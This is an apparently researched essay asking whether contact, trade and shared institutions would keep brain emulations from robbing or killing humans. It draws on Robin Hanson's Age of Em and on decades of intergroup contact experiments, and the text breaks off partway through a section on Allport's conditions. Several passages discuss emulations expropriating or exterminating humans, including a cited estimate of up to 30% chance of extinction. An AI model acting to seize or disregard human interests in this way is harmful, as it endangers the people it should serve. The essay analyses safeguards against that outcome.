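# Contact, trade and economic interdependence as restraints on hostility from brain emulations toward humans

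## Brain emulations and the ties that might keep them peaceful toward humans

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human. Futurists and science fiction writers have long discussed the idea, and some economists, philosophers and computer scientists now ask what a society with emulations would look like, including how emulations would treat biological humans. Emulations could think much faster than humans and multiply by copying, so they might soon hold most of the power on Earth. Some writers hope that friendship, trade and common institutions would keep them from using it to rob or kill humans. The relevant evidence comes from studies of human groups and states, so any conclusion about emulations is an inference.

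### What an emulation is, and how it could be copied and sped up

In MIT Technology Review's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes making an emulation by scanning a particular brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a computer model that processes signals the same way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably make something up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. An emulation in this sense should also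 keep the original person's affections and grudges, which matters a good deal for how it would treat humans.

Researchers think a human brain emulation is probably a few decades off, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026). The article reports that they have basic models of nearly all the neurons in a roundworm and a fruit fly, and expect full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years. When videos of a simulated fly brain playing computer games spread online that September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

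Hanson (2016), *The Age of Em* ("em" is his short word for an emulation), is the most detailed account of what might happen once the technology works. In Hanson's account, the ability to copy emulations makes the biggest difference. Anyone with blank hardware and access to an emulation could start a second one with the same memories and habits, and the two would drift apart as their experiences differed. Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan. He expects most copies to be temporary. An emulation would split off a duplicate for a task lasting perhaps an hour, and the duplicate would then end or retire.

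An emulation's speed is adjustable too. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Running one a thousand times faster would therefore cost about a thousand times as much per clock hour, but about the same per hour of the emulation's thought. An employer who pays by the task could get the work done sooner for almost no extra money. In MIT IDE's interview *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson put the typical speed at 1,000 times human. At that speed, an emulation experiences 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. If a human takes a day to answer its message, the emulation waits almost three subjective years.

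### A world where humans live on investments

Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations are cheap, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them. Under those assumptions, human wages disappear quickly. Employers can rent hardware and copy a good worker, and they keep doing so as long as a job pays more than the hardware costs. Hanson calculates that once the copies of about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its supporting utilities.

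Humans cannot compete at that price. Earlier machines left people plenty to do because machines and people were good at different things. But Hanson told MIT IDE that emulations are so similar to humans that they are very close substitutes. If they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them.

Humans would own the whole economy when the first emulation starts up, and in Hanson's scenario that economy then doubles about once a month. The human share of the world's wealth falls, but the total amount that humans own grows fast, and most of them live comfortably on the returns, away from the few hot, dense cities where emulations cluster. But Hanson told Gizmodo, for *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work, such as shares, land or patents, and that those without them "may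 or may not get charity" from other humans.

He also assumed that other forms of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That guess was defensible in 2016 but looks poor now. If it is wrong, the labor of emulations may lose value too. How they would treat humans would still matter, as long as emulations exist and hold a good deal of power.

### The retiree argument

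Hanson explains why emulations might let humans keep their shares in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, quoted in a June 2016 review on Econlib. Humans with investments and no jobs would resemble today's retirees, who own a lot and produce little. Hanson argues that workers today do not kill retirees and divide up their savings because doing so would endanger the legal, financial and political order on which workers themselves rely, and because workers have many direct social ties to retirees. He concludes that emulations may likewise be "reluctant to expropriate or exterminate ordinary humans" if they rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties to humans.

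Hanson acknowledges a gap in the analogy between humans and retirees. Workers expect to retire, so they have a selfish reason to want retirees left alone, but no emulation expects to become a biological human. He answers that emulations retire too. Their minds grow inflexible with experience, so after about a century of subjective time at work they can no longer compete with younger emulations and move to cheap, slow hardware, where they are vulnerable in much the same way as humans. A working emulation that helped establish a rule allowing the unproductive to be dispossessed would therefore endanger its own retirement.

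This is a reasonable repair, but it protects humans only if emulations see the two kinds of retiree as one class. The passage also omits that today's retirees vote in large numbers, in the same elections as everybody else. Humans in the scenario would be a small minority. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible. If humans voted under such a rule, each human's vote would have a thousandth of the weight of a typical emulation's.

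Hanson makes only a modest claim for the argument. Caplan objected that minds living through millennia in a single human year would have many chances to turn on humans. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He added that the whole era might last only a year or two, and that he could say little about what came after it. When the two debated in public that October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant at most 30%.

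His practical advice follows from the two conditions. In the book he recommends, among other policies, integrating and mixing the institutions of emulations and humans. In Overcoming Bias' *Fuller on Age of Em* he describes a basically peaceful relation in which both sides share financial, legal and political institutions. Nobody would forbid humans to live among emulations, but limited means would encourage them to move away. This separation is in tension with the hope for many direct social ties.

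### How contact, trade and shared institutions are supposed to work

Hanson's two conditions involve different mechanisms, and a third, trade, is often confused with them. Each restrains emulations by making them less willing to harm humans or by making the harm less worthwhile. It helps to distinguish the three because each can fail without the others failing.

Contact affects attitudes. An emulation that talks with humans, works beside them or counts some of them as family comes to like and trust those people, and may extend the feeling to humans it has never met. Psychologists call that extension generalization. Without it, a few thousand emulations fond of a few thousand humans would do little for the billions of others.

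Trade can discourage violence. If emulations get something from humans that they could not easily replace, then killing or robbing the suppliers means going without it. The two sides are interdependent when each would suffer such a loss if dealings stopped. This restraint can work without goodwill, but only if humans have something to sell. Hanson's scenario starts from the premise that humans can no longer sell their labor, which is the main thing they sell now.

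If emulations and humans rely on the same institutions to protect their property, emulations that attack humans put their own property at risk. This could restrain them even if humans supplied nothing, because an attack could damage the rules that secure everybody's holdings. Suppose humans own a tenth of all assets and emulations own the rest. If emulations seize the human tenth and frighten owners and lenders so much that all assets lose more than a tenth of their value, the emulations end up poorer than they started. If humans owned only a hundredth, a drop of just over one percent would be enough, though a theft that small might also frighten fewer people.

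The calculation changes if a small group seizes human property, because the group keeps the proceeds while everyone shares the loss. The argument also depends on emulations seeing an attack on human property as a threat to their own, but they might find a way to remove humans' legal protection while keeping their own property rights.

An emulation has more reason than most property owners to care about secure property, because someone could steal the computer it lives on. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, which could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the technology's safety depends largely on whether owners can enforce property rights in computing time. If owners can, emulation looks comparatively safe; if computing time is easy to steal, its arrival is more likely to destabilize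 relations between human states. Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Secure computers are close to a precondition for shared institutions to restrain emulations, since emulations that cannot protect their own hardware by law would lose little legal protection by attacking humans.

### Hostility and indifference

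Hostility here means a willingness to harm humans, from taking their property to killing them. Indifference, the absence of any concern for what happens to them, can lead to the same acts. Scientific American's opinion piece *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* finds Hanson's picture of humans living on dividends too optimistic. Its author expects emulations to find a way to take all that income, after which humans would go extinct unless the emulations chose to support them. This could happen without any emulation hating humans.

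Humans could also die from emulations' indifference, even without a theft. In a comment on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post, a reader used annual world cement production as a proxy for industrial output, assumed solar cells about a micron thick, and calculated that an economy doubling every month would need only about two years to surround the sun with solar collectors. The estimate is debatable, but an economy growing at anything like that rate could take the land and sunlight that humans live on simply because they were useful.

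Trade and shared institutions work best on indifferent emulations, because they give them selfish reasons to leave humans alone, whether or not they care about them. Law can also limit careless harm, so long as courts enforce a human landowner's right to refuse a sale. Both are weaker against real hostility, since people who hate a group will sometimes accept large losses to hurt it. Contact is the restraint meant to reduce hostility itself, and it can also turn indifference into concern. It may be the only one of the three that helps a human who owns nothing and makes nothing that emulations want. Emulations would lose no trade by killing such a person and would break no property rule by letting that person starve.

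### The goodwill an emulation starts with

An emulation would start out closer to humans than the sides in most human conflicts are to each other. On its first day it would remember a human childhood, and its parents and friends might all be human. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, counted this as an attraction of emulations over other artificial minds: "They have our values." Her next slide showed soldiers marching, apparently as a reminder that people with those values still fight wars. The essay *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, argues that humans are not reliably on one another's side, so copies of humans would not be either.

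Whether emulations keep whatever goodwill they start with depends first on which people are copied. Most emulations would be copies of a few hundred or a thousand people, whose attitudes would therefore matter far more than the human average. Caplan thinks that owners would choose to copy docile workers and that emulations would therefore pose no serious threat. Hanson expects the people copied to be closer to the few hundred most productive alive today, who are not known for being docile.

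Salamon warned that competition can remove values that do not help a mind do its job, and affection for slow, distant, unemployed humans may be one of them. Copying could help preserve that affection. If a team started each day's workers from the same saved copy, the workers would always remember having seen their human friends quite recently.

Copying also weakens old ties. A million copies of one woman would all remember the same mother, but the mother could keep in touch with only a handful of them. In the book, Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude toward humans but not respect. He also lists a division in emulation society between those who remember the human era and those who do not.

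## What contact between groups does to prejudice

If the affection that emulations inherit for humans wears away, contact would have to renew it. Psychologists have studied for more than seventy years whether contact between two groups improves their members' opinions of each other, and it usually does. But the effect has looked smaller as the research has improved, and goodwill toward the people someone has met often doesn't extend to the rest of their group. The evidence also comes entirely from contact between humans, who live at the same speed and mostly in the same places.

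### Allport's four conditions

The best-known version of the idea is the contact hypothesis, which the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). It holds that personal dealings between members of two groups reduce prejudice under suitable conditions. Allport drew on studies of desegregating housing and workplaces in the United States. *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew, 1998) describes one that compared mixed housing projects in New York City with similar segregated ones in Newark. About 75% of the white housewives in the mixed projects favored interracial housing, against 25% in the segregated ones.

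Allport named four conditions for contact to reduce prejudice. The groups should have equal status within the situation, whatever their standing outside it. They should share a goal, as members of a sports team do. They should have to cooperate to reach it, without competing against each other. And authorities, law or custom should support the contact, so that people expect approval for being friendly. White tenants in mixed housing expected their neighbors to approve of friendliness across racial lines, while those in segregated projects feared ostracism for it.

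Gordon Allport expected little good from casual encounters. He warned that without deeper engagement, "the more contact the more trouble", as quoted in *What have we learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck et al., 2019), a review of later experiments.

### How contact could change someone

Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, pointed out that the hypothesis predicts when contact will help but not how. He proposed four processes, the most obvious of which is learning. Someone who meets members of another group may discover that a belief about them was false. Early theorists relied mainly on learning, but people are good at protecting their stereotypes. Contrary evidence tends to change a stereotype only if it is stark, appears often and in many situations, and involves people who seem typical of their group.

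Contact can also change behavior before it changes beliefs. A new job or team obliges people to treat members of the other group decently, and they may then revise their attitudes to match their behavior. First meetings between groups are often tense, but the anxiety usually fades with further contact, and friendship can bring sympathy and admiration. People who know another group well may also come to see their own group's customs as only one way of living, and judge outsiders less narrowly.

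Friendship can involve all four processes, so Pettigrew added a fifth condition, that contact should give people the chance to become friends. His evidence came from surveys of about 3,800 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Those with friends from other groups were less prejudiced on five measures. Prejudiced people also avoid such friendships, so Pettigrew estimated the influence in each direction and found that friendship reduced prejudice more (a path coefficient of 0.21) than prejudice reduced friendship (0.14). The estimates assume that living in a mixed neighborhood affects prejudice only by making these friendships more likely, which is plausible but hard to check with a single survey.

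If the same processes operate in emulations, learning about humans would probably matter least at first, because an emulation would remember being human. Contact would mainly need to maintain habits and friendships. Reassessing their own group might become more important later, once emulations had their own customs and humans were the main reminder of other ways to live.

### Why the estimates fell

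*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants from 38 countries. On average, contact was associated with a reduction in prejudice of about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to a position more tolerant than about two thirds of people. Pettigrew and Tropp found a benefit even where Allport's conditions were missing, and it extended to the other group as a whole. They saw little need for further proof that contact generally reduces prejudice.

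Most of their evidence could not establish cause and effect. By Paluck and colleagues' count, only 5% of the studies were experiments. Another 71% were surveys, and 24% compared people who had experienced contact with people who had not, without random assignment. Tolerant people may seek out more contact, so a survey could show a strong link even if contact changed nobody's mind.

Paluck and colleagues therefore kept only the 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, almost the same as before, and 24 of the 27 results pointed toward less prejudice. But the larger experiments had smaller effects, a pattern that would arise if researchers wrote up small experiments mainly when the results were striking. In three cases the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, which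 makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterward. The average effect in those three was 0.016, against 0.451 in the others. That is a very large gap, but three experiments are too few to settle the matter.

A few years later there were enough such experiments for a proper test. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, the economist Matt Lowe (2025) searched three registries where researchers post the design and main outcomes of their experiments in advance. Of 2,483 entries, 53 fitted his criteria, and he could find results for 41. Those 41 experiments had 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He counted only the outcomes the researchers had registered as primary.

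Twenty-five of the 41 experiments tested the effect of contact alone, for example by putting some people on mixed sports teams and others on teams drawn from one group. Their average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise a yes-or-no outcome from 50% to 54%. Twenty-two, including some of the same experiments, compared contact combined with something else, such as job training, to no program at all. Their average effect was 0.13 standard deviations. Results varied from place to place, and Lowe estimates that about three quarters of future programs would have a positive effect.

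The newest estimate looks more encouraging. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* (August 2026) pooled 209 outcomes from 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.29. Clochard included both registered and unregistered experiments and used all the main outcomes in each paper. The average in registered studies alone was 0.15.

That is still a little higher than either of Lowe's figures. Clochard's exclusion of online contact cannot explain the difference, because the seven online experiments in Lowe's sample had unusually large effects. Clochard also put contact alone and bundled programs together, so 0.13 is the fairer comparison for many of the papers. The choice of outcomes probably matters too. For the 13 experiments that Lowe's sample shared with an earlier version of Clochard's analysis, Lowe's method gives an average of 0.04 and Clochard's gave 0.12.

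Clochard found signs that researchers had held back weak results, or had tried several analyses and reported the best. Correcting for the first problem lowers the average effect from 0.29 to 0.24. A deliberately harsh correction for the second, which sets aside every significant favorable result and reconstructs the average from the rest, still leaves an effect of 0.17. But a guess about untried kinds of contact, such as contact between humans and emulations, should start nearer to Lowe's tenth of a standard deviation, because his figure depends least on what researchers chose to report.

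Meeting Allport's conditions does not seem to produce the larger effects. Lowe found that the 14 in-person experiments that met all four had slightly smaller effects than average. But comparisons between experiments can mislead because the experiments differ in many other ways. Researchers who vary one condition within a single experiment tend to find that it helps. In a factory in West Bengal, the economist Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Mixing tended to improve the Hindus' attitudes only on tasks that required constant coordination, even though mixed teams were less productive at those tasks.

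That result is discouraging for the emulation case. If people warm to each other when they have to coordinate all day, shared work is a valuable form of contact, but humans in Hanson's scenario no longer have jobs.

### From a few people to the whole group

Contact with emulations would protect most humans only through generalization, and two experiments with sports teams show how far that can fall short.

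In 2014 the armed group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and displaced about 100,000 Christians, many of whom believed their Muslim neighbors had been complicit. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, organized two-month amateur football leagues for displaced Christians. Each team received three extra players, who were Muslims who had also fled ISIS on some randomly chosen teams and Christians on the rest. Teammates needed one another to win, and local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues, so the contact came close to Allport's ideal.

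Contact worked well on the field. Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would not mind a mixed team next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

Mousa also tested how the players treated Muslims they did not know. She gave them vouchers for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, 40 minutes away by car, invited them to a mixed dinner with dancing, and let them donate a dollar to either a Christian organization or a neutral one that helped both faiths. She detected no difference between players from mixed and all-Christian teams on any of these measures. Players from mixed teams were also no more comfortable with Muslims as neighbors and no less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for Christian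 suffering, though they were more likely to call Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary. The experiment had a few hundred players at most, so it could have missed a small effect on strangers, but not one as large as the effect on training.

Lowe ran a similar experiment with cricket teams in India, assigning men at random to teams of one caste or several. When they later picked a team for a future match, those who had played only with men of other castes chose about 50% more players from other castes. They also traded with and befriended other-caste men who had not been on their team, but these effects were weaker, and Lowe does not think they amount to generalization beyond the village's social network. He also varied the opponents' caste. Playing against men of other castes may have made relations slightly worse, though the estimate is imprecise.

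Lowe found that contact had a smaller effect on attitudes and behavior toward the group in general than on outcomes that included the people met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations across the experiments that measured both, but there were only about a dozen of these. Clochard also found a smaller effect for the group in general, but the difference was slight.

Pettigrew argued that goodwill toward a friend from another group is hard to extend to the whole group, partly because people tend to befriend those who share their interests and values. Such friends are often untypical of their group, and goodwill spreads best from people who seem typical, because an untypical friend is easily treated as an exception. He proposed letting the two sides forget about their groups at first and become conscious of them again once they know each other.

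Meeting more members of the other group may also help. In an experiment in India by Lowe and three colleagues, some Hindus worked with the same Muslim for six days and others worked with a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed more social and economic ties. Only those who changed partners revised their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed behavior toward Muslims in general.

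The humans an emulation knew best would probably be family and old friends, whom it already had reason to think of as special. If the human findings carry over, such an emulation might do a great deal for its sister without caring any more than before about her neighbors. Some psychologists have found that people think better of another group merely from knowing that someone in their own group has a friend there. In a clan of thousands of copies, a few with human friends might therefore improve the others' view of humans. But the evidence for this effect is uneven. Researchers in Lebanon surveyed the parents of teenagers who had attended classes with members of another group and found almost no effect on the parents.

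### Long contact, and contact that backfires

Neither Lowe nor Clochard found that longer contact had larger effects, and some of the longest experiments had very little effect. This is evidence against the idea that the experiments were too short, although half of those in Lowe's sample involved an hour of contact or less.

The Norwegian army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they spent more than a thousand hours together. The recruits held the same rank, shared a common purpose, had to cooperate in their work and answered to a strict authority. Lowe summarizes what two research teams found. Soldiers who roomed with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic. They were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live, and their views on immigrants and welfare did not change. Men who roomed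 with women held more egalitarian views about gender at the end of the camp, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

In a larger test, researchers randomized the seating charts for more than two thousand pupils in Hungarian schools. Some pupils therefore spent several hundred hours beside a classmate of another ethnicity or sex, but the researchers detected no effect on discrimination, friendships or beliefs about the other sex's ability.

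Some well-designed programs have made people less willing to mix. In Lebanon, Salma Mousa and colleagues placed Lebanese and Syrian youths in mixed or separate classes for a 12-week program of psychological and social support. Two weeks after the program ended, those from the mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for the drop.

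Something similar happened at youth camps in West Bengal, where a team including Ghosh and Lowe assigned boys to teams that were either half Muslim or one-fifth Muslim. Boys with more teammates from the other religion became less willing to play with a stranger from it, by 0.22 standard deviations, and again the result came mainly from the dominant group, here the Hindus. Mousa's team suggested that people may have had all the contact they wanted during the program. Still, both Hindus and Muslims who attended the Indian camps had better relations with the other group than boys who stayed home, and their new friendships lasted at least a year.

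Two experiments are limited evidence. Still, in the scenario that worries people, emulations would be the dominant group, and their attitudes would matter most for human safety.

### Bad encounters and the freedom to leave

Researchers design most contact experiments to be pleasant, but ordinary contact also includes insults, misunderstandings and quarrels. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) pooled 238 samples with 152,985 participants to compare the effects of good and bad encounters. The correlation between good contact and lower prejudice was 0.23, and that between bad contact and higher prejudice was 0.37, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

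About 85% of the samples came from surveys taken at a single point in time, so it is uncertain whether contact affects prejudice or the reverse. Hostile people may get into more arguments, or remember them better. People usually report more good encounters than bad ones, so the mild benefits of many good encounters might outweigh the serious harm of an occasional bad one.

Paolini and colleagues expected bad contact to do most damage where people can choose whether to meet again. People who have a pleasant meeting go back and come to see the other group as more varied, while those who have an unpleasant one stay away, so nothing corrects their first impression. To test this, the researchers sorted the studies by eight signs of how much choice participants had.

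The results were mixed. On four of the eight signs of choice, the gap between bad and good contact was larger where people had more choice, as predicted. For example, where people could decline to take part in the study, bad contact had a correlation with prejudice of about 0.40 and good contact about 0.25. Where they could not decline, the gap disappeared, although only seven samples of bad contact fell into that category. Choice made little difference on two other signs, and on the last two the gap was larger where people had less choice. One of those two was the most direct sign, whether people could get out of the contact itself. Among people who could not, the correlations were roughly 0.45 for bad contact and 0.19 for good, compared with 0.36 and 0.25 among those who could. Perhaps being stuck with an unpleasant person is worse than meeting one and leaving, but this result also rests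 on only seven samples of bad contact without a way out.

So it is unclear whether the freedom to leave makes bad contact more harmful on balance. The reasoning about first impressions is still worth taking seriously for emulations, because most of them could probably avoid humans altogether. An emulation that found one human tiresome might never meet another. The bias toward bad encounters was also clearest in contact with stigmatized groups, and emulations might well look down on humans who could no longer do useful work.

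### What the studies measure

Hardly any of this research measures violence. Of Clochard's 209 outcomes, 152 came from survey questions, 21 from experimental games such as dividing money with a partner, and 11 from reaction-time tests meant to reveal unspoken associations. The remaining 25 were everyday behavior, such as trading goods or choosing a roommate. Researchers took 117 of the measurements during contact or immediately after it.

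Reducing prejudice may not stop people from robbing or killing members of another group. Someone can like the members of a group and still vote to take its land. Organized violence may need only a determined minority and a majority that stands aside, so a small shift in average opinion might not prevent it. Average opinion is also a poor guide to the views of the most hostile people, who matter most here. Pettigrew notes that deeply prejudiced people both avoid contact and resist its effects.

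He also cites a study in which non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews during the Second World War reported more close childhood friendships with members of other groups. These friendships may have given some of them a reason to help, though what they later did could also have affected how they remembered their childhoods. If emulations behaved the same way, some would hide or defend humans during an attack. The rescuers saved many lives but could not stop the killing.

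The experiment in Lowe's review that dealt most directly with violence took place in Nigeria, amid conflict between farmers and pastoralists. Researchers working with the aid organization Mercy Corps randomly chose ten communities for an 18-month program and compared them with five others. Committees from both groups spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, residents discussed the causes of the conflict at public forums, and community leaders received help with mediation. Afterward, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes and greater physical security, and pastoralists were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents had not taken part in the activities, so the researchers credited a change in what the whole community found acceptable. This is some of the most encouraging evidence on violence in this literature, but the program combined contact with money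 and mediation, and people may feel safer without suffering fewer attacks.

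## Contact when emulations live in separate virtual places

The Nigerian farmers and pastoralists at least used the same markets, but emulations and humans might share very few places. Hanson writes in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* that many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, would live in a few dense cities. He told MIT IDE that they would leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while".

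Most emulations would work and play in virtual reality, where humans could visit them using a headset or a keyboard, although the difference in speed would make conversation hard. The bigger problem is that emulations may not want visitors. Employers would usually copy whole teams, whose members would work, socialize and retire together. Hanson expects these teams to keep their friendships inside the team, partly because outside company would make their work less predictable. Each emulation would also have a clan of near-twins, so it would have company even if it never met a human.

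An emulation might also distrust a human who approached it. Hanson expects emulations to suspect that any unusual experience is a simulation built to test their loyalty or extract their secrets. They could usually check whom they were talking to, but a friendly message from an unknown human would still be unusual in a working day.

### Sharing a place without meeting

One response is to mix humans and emulations, either by having humans live in emulation cities or by building virtual places open to both. Research on human cities suggests this would help less than people might hope.

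*Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities* (2022) used American mobile phone data to trace who crossed paths with whom. It found that everyday encounters were more segregated by income in large cities, even though rich and poor people are close together there. Stanford News' *Big cities foster socioeconomic segregation. Here’s how we can fix that* reports the researchers' explanation that large cities give people more choice. Everybody in a town with one diner eats there, while in New York a dinner can cost $10 or $1,000 and people sort themselves accordingly. Virtual reality would offer far more choice than New York.

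The researchers also found less segregation in large cities whose busiest malls and plazas lay between rich and poor neighborhoods. That layout would be hard to imitate in virtual reality, where an emulation can go straight to wherever it wants, so a shared virtual plaza would have to offer emulations something they couldn't get at home.

Even people who share a place often befriend their own kind. In *Social capital II*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) studied the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users, whom they ranked by social class using measures such as education and neighborhood income. People in the lower half had 22.4% fewer friends from the upper half than they would have had if friendships ignored class. About half of the social distance between the classes arose because they belonged to different schools, neighborhoods and other groups, and the rest because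 people befriended members of the other class within their groups less often than they would have by chance.

This second tendency varied considerably by setting. In neighborhoods, people in the lower half befriended people in the upper half 17% less often than expected from the local mix. In religious groups they did so 3% more often, and the same people showed much less bias inside their religious groups than outside them. This gives some hope for emulations, because Hanson expects them to be more religious than people today and expects traditional religions to survive. A congregation of humans and emulations might be a better meeting place than a mixed city. But American religious groups are highly segregated by income, so few people benefit.

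Where two groups have a history of conflict, living nearby may not lead to more conversation. Marinucci, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Desegregating spaces*, asked teenagers in two divided UK cities to log their conversations on a phone app for up to six days and to switch on location tracking when they went out. In Bradford, where the divisions are ethnic, teenagers were more likely to talk to someone from another group in districts where more such people lived. The odds were roughly 30% higher for each rise of ten percentage points in the other groups' share of residents. In Belfast, the researchers detected no such link between Catholics and Protestants, and conversations between the two groups were less comfortable in districts where more of the other group lived.

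In both cities, a pleasant conversation with someone from another group tended to precede time spent in districts where that group was larger. If the conversations caused people to spend time there, contact could slowly reduce segregation. But with only 15 participants in Belfast and 30 in Bradford, the results are suggestive at best.

### Contact through a screen

There is good reason to think virtual contact could work well. The seven online experiments in Lowe's review had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the in-person ones, and the difference remained after he allowed for how long the contact lasted and when the researchers measured its effects. Six of the seven used only text messages, and six brought together supporters of opposing political parties. In one, Americans discussed the 2020 election online with a supporter of the other party, while a comparison group wrote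 essays about it alone. Three days later, those who had talked were 0.36 standard deviations less hostile to the other party than those who had written essays.

Lowe offers three possible explanations. People may feel less anxious online than in person. Researchers may run online experiments more carefully, with participants paying closer attention to the conversation and the survey. Or participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which could happen more easily in an artificial setting.

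There is little reason to expect the advantage to carry over to emulations unless it comes from reduced anxiety. *Investigating the Influence of Intergroup Contact in Virtual Reality on Empathy* offers some support for that explanation, citing a pooled analysis in which lower anxiety and greater empathy explained more of contact's effect than better knowledge of the other group did. But powerful emulations probably wouldn't be nervous about meeting humans. Humans might be nervous about meeting them, but the emulations' attitudes matter most for human safety.

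Text-chat experiments outside party politics are more relevant here. Fiona White, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, developed E-contact, in which members of two groups chat by text in real time and cooperate on a task. The short version takes about 15 minutes. White and others have reported benefits for Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, for Turks and Kurds, and for other groups. A longer program in Australia reduced bias among Muslim and Catholic pupils who had little contact with each other's faith, and the reduction was still present a year later.

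*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on online discussions among 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras, whose groups have a long history of segregation and conflict. Adding a conversational agent, a program that takes part in the discussion, reduced both prejudice and anxiety. The experiment was small, but it suggests that online contact can help even when groups are not already on good terms.

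Researchers arrange these conversations to go well. Bond, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, studied ordinary online contact by surveying about a thousand Black and White residents of the United Kingdom and about a thousand Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. In both surveys, good face-to-face contact was more common than other kinds of contact and more strongly linked to low prejudice, though online contact also had an independent link. Bad encounters online were generally more strongly linked to prejudice than bad encounters in person. Surveys like these can't show whether the contact or the prejudice came first, and nobody knows whether meeting in very good virtual reality would work more like chatting online or more like meeting in person.

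Contact may not require a second person. The psychologists Richard Crisp and Rhiannon Turner proposed that people can reduce their prejudice by imagining a relaxed, pleasant meeting with a stranger from another group. The exercise takes a few minutes, and a review of more than 70 studies found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. Critics object that the benefits may be brief and that participants can guess the purpose. Estimates for real contact fell sharply once researchers registered their plans in advance, so this estimate may be too high as well. Hanson expects emulations to keep recordings of their lives, which would give them richer material than imagination. An emulation could replay an afternoon with a human friend whenever it wanted to.

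### Too few humans to go around

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and a trillion emulations, and each human is friends with five emulations. That makes 40 billion friendships, so at most 4% of emulations have a human friend. For every emulation to have one, each human would need to be friends with 125 emulations.

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the number of emulations. With 100 billion emulations, 40% would have a human friend. But Hanson expects the emulation economy to grow mostly through population growth. If the population doubled every month, as the economy might, and humans made no new friends, that 40% would fall to 2.5% in four months.

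Copying makes friendships between emulations and humans harder to count, because every copy of an emulation with a human friend would remember that friend. A human who set aside two hours a day for a thousand copies would have about seven seconds for each.

It would be more practical for the human to stay in touch with one emulation that served as the template for new copies. Suppose the 1,000 most heavily copied people each kept ten human friends in this way. Nearly every emulation would remember a human friend, but together they would remember only 10,000 humans, or one in 800,000. Everybody else would depend on emulations extending the goodwill they felt toward their friends to other humans, which is the effect that contact between humans has most often failed to produce.

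Temporary copies create the reverse problem, which is contact that no surviving emulation remembers. Hanson expects that it will be easy to meet famous emulations but hard to get them to remember you, presumably because a celebrity can split off a copy for the meeting and end the copy afterward. Emulations could meet humans the same way. A human might have hundreds of friendly conversations with copies that ended the same day, and no surviving emulation would think better of humans as a result.

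### Allport's conditions between humans and emulations

Equal status looks like the hardest of Allport's four conditions to meet. Hanson expects emulations to form classes by speed, with faster ones ranking higher. A human would think at a thousandth of the typical emulation's speed, and so would rank with retired emulations.

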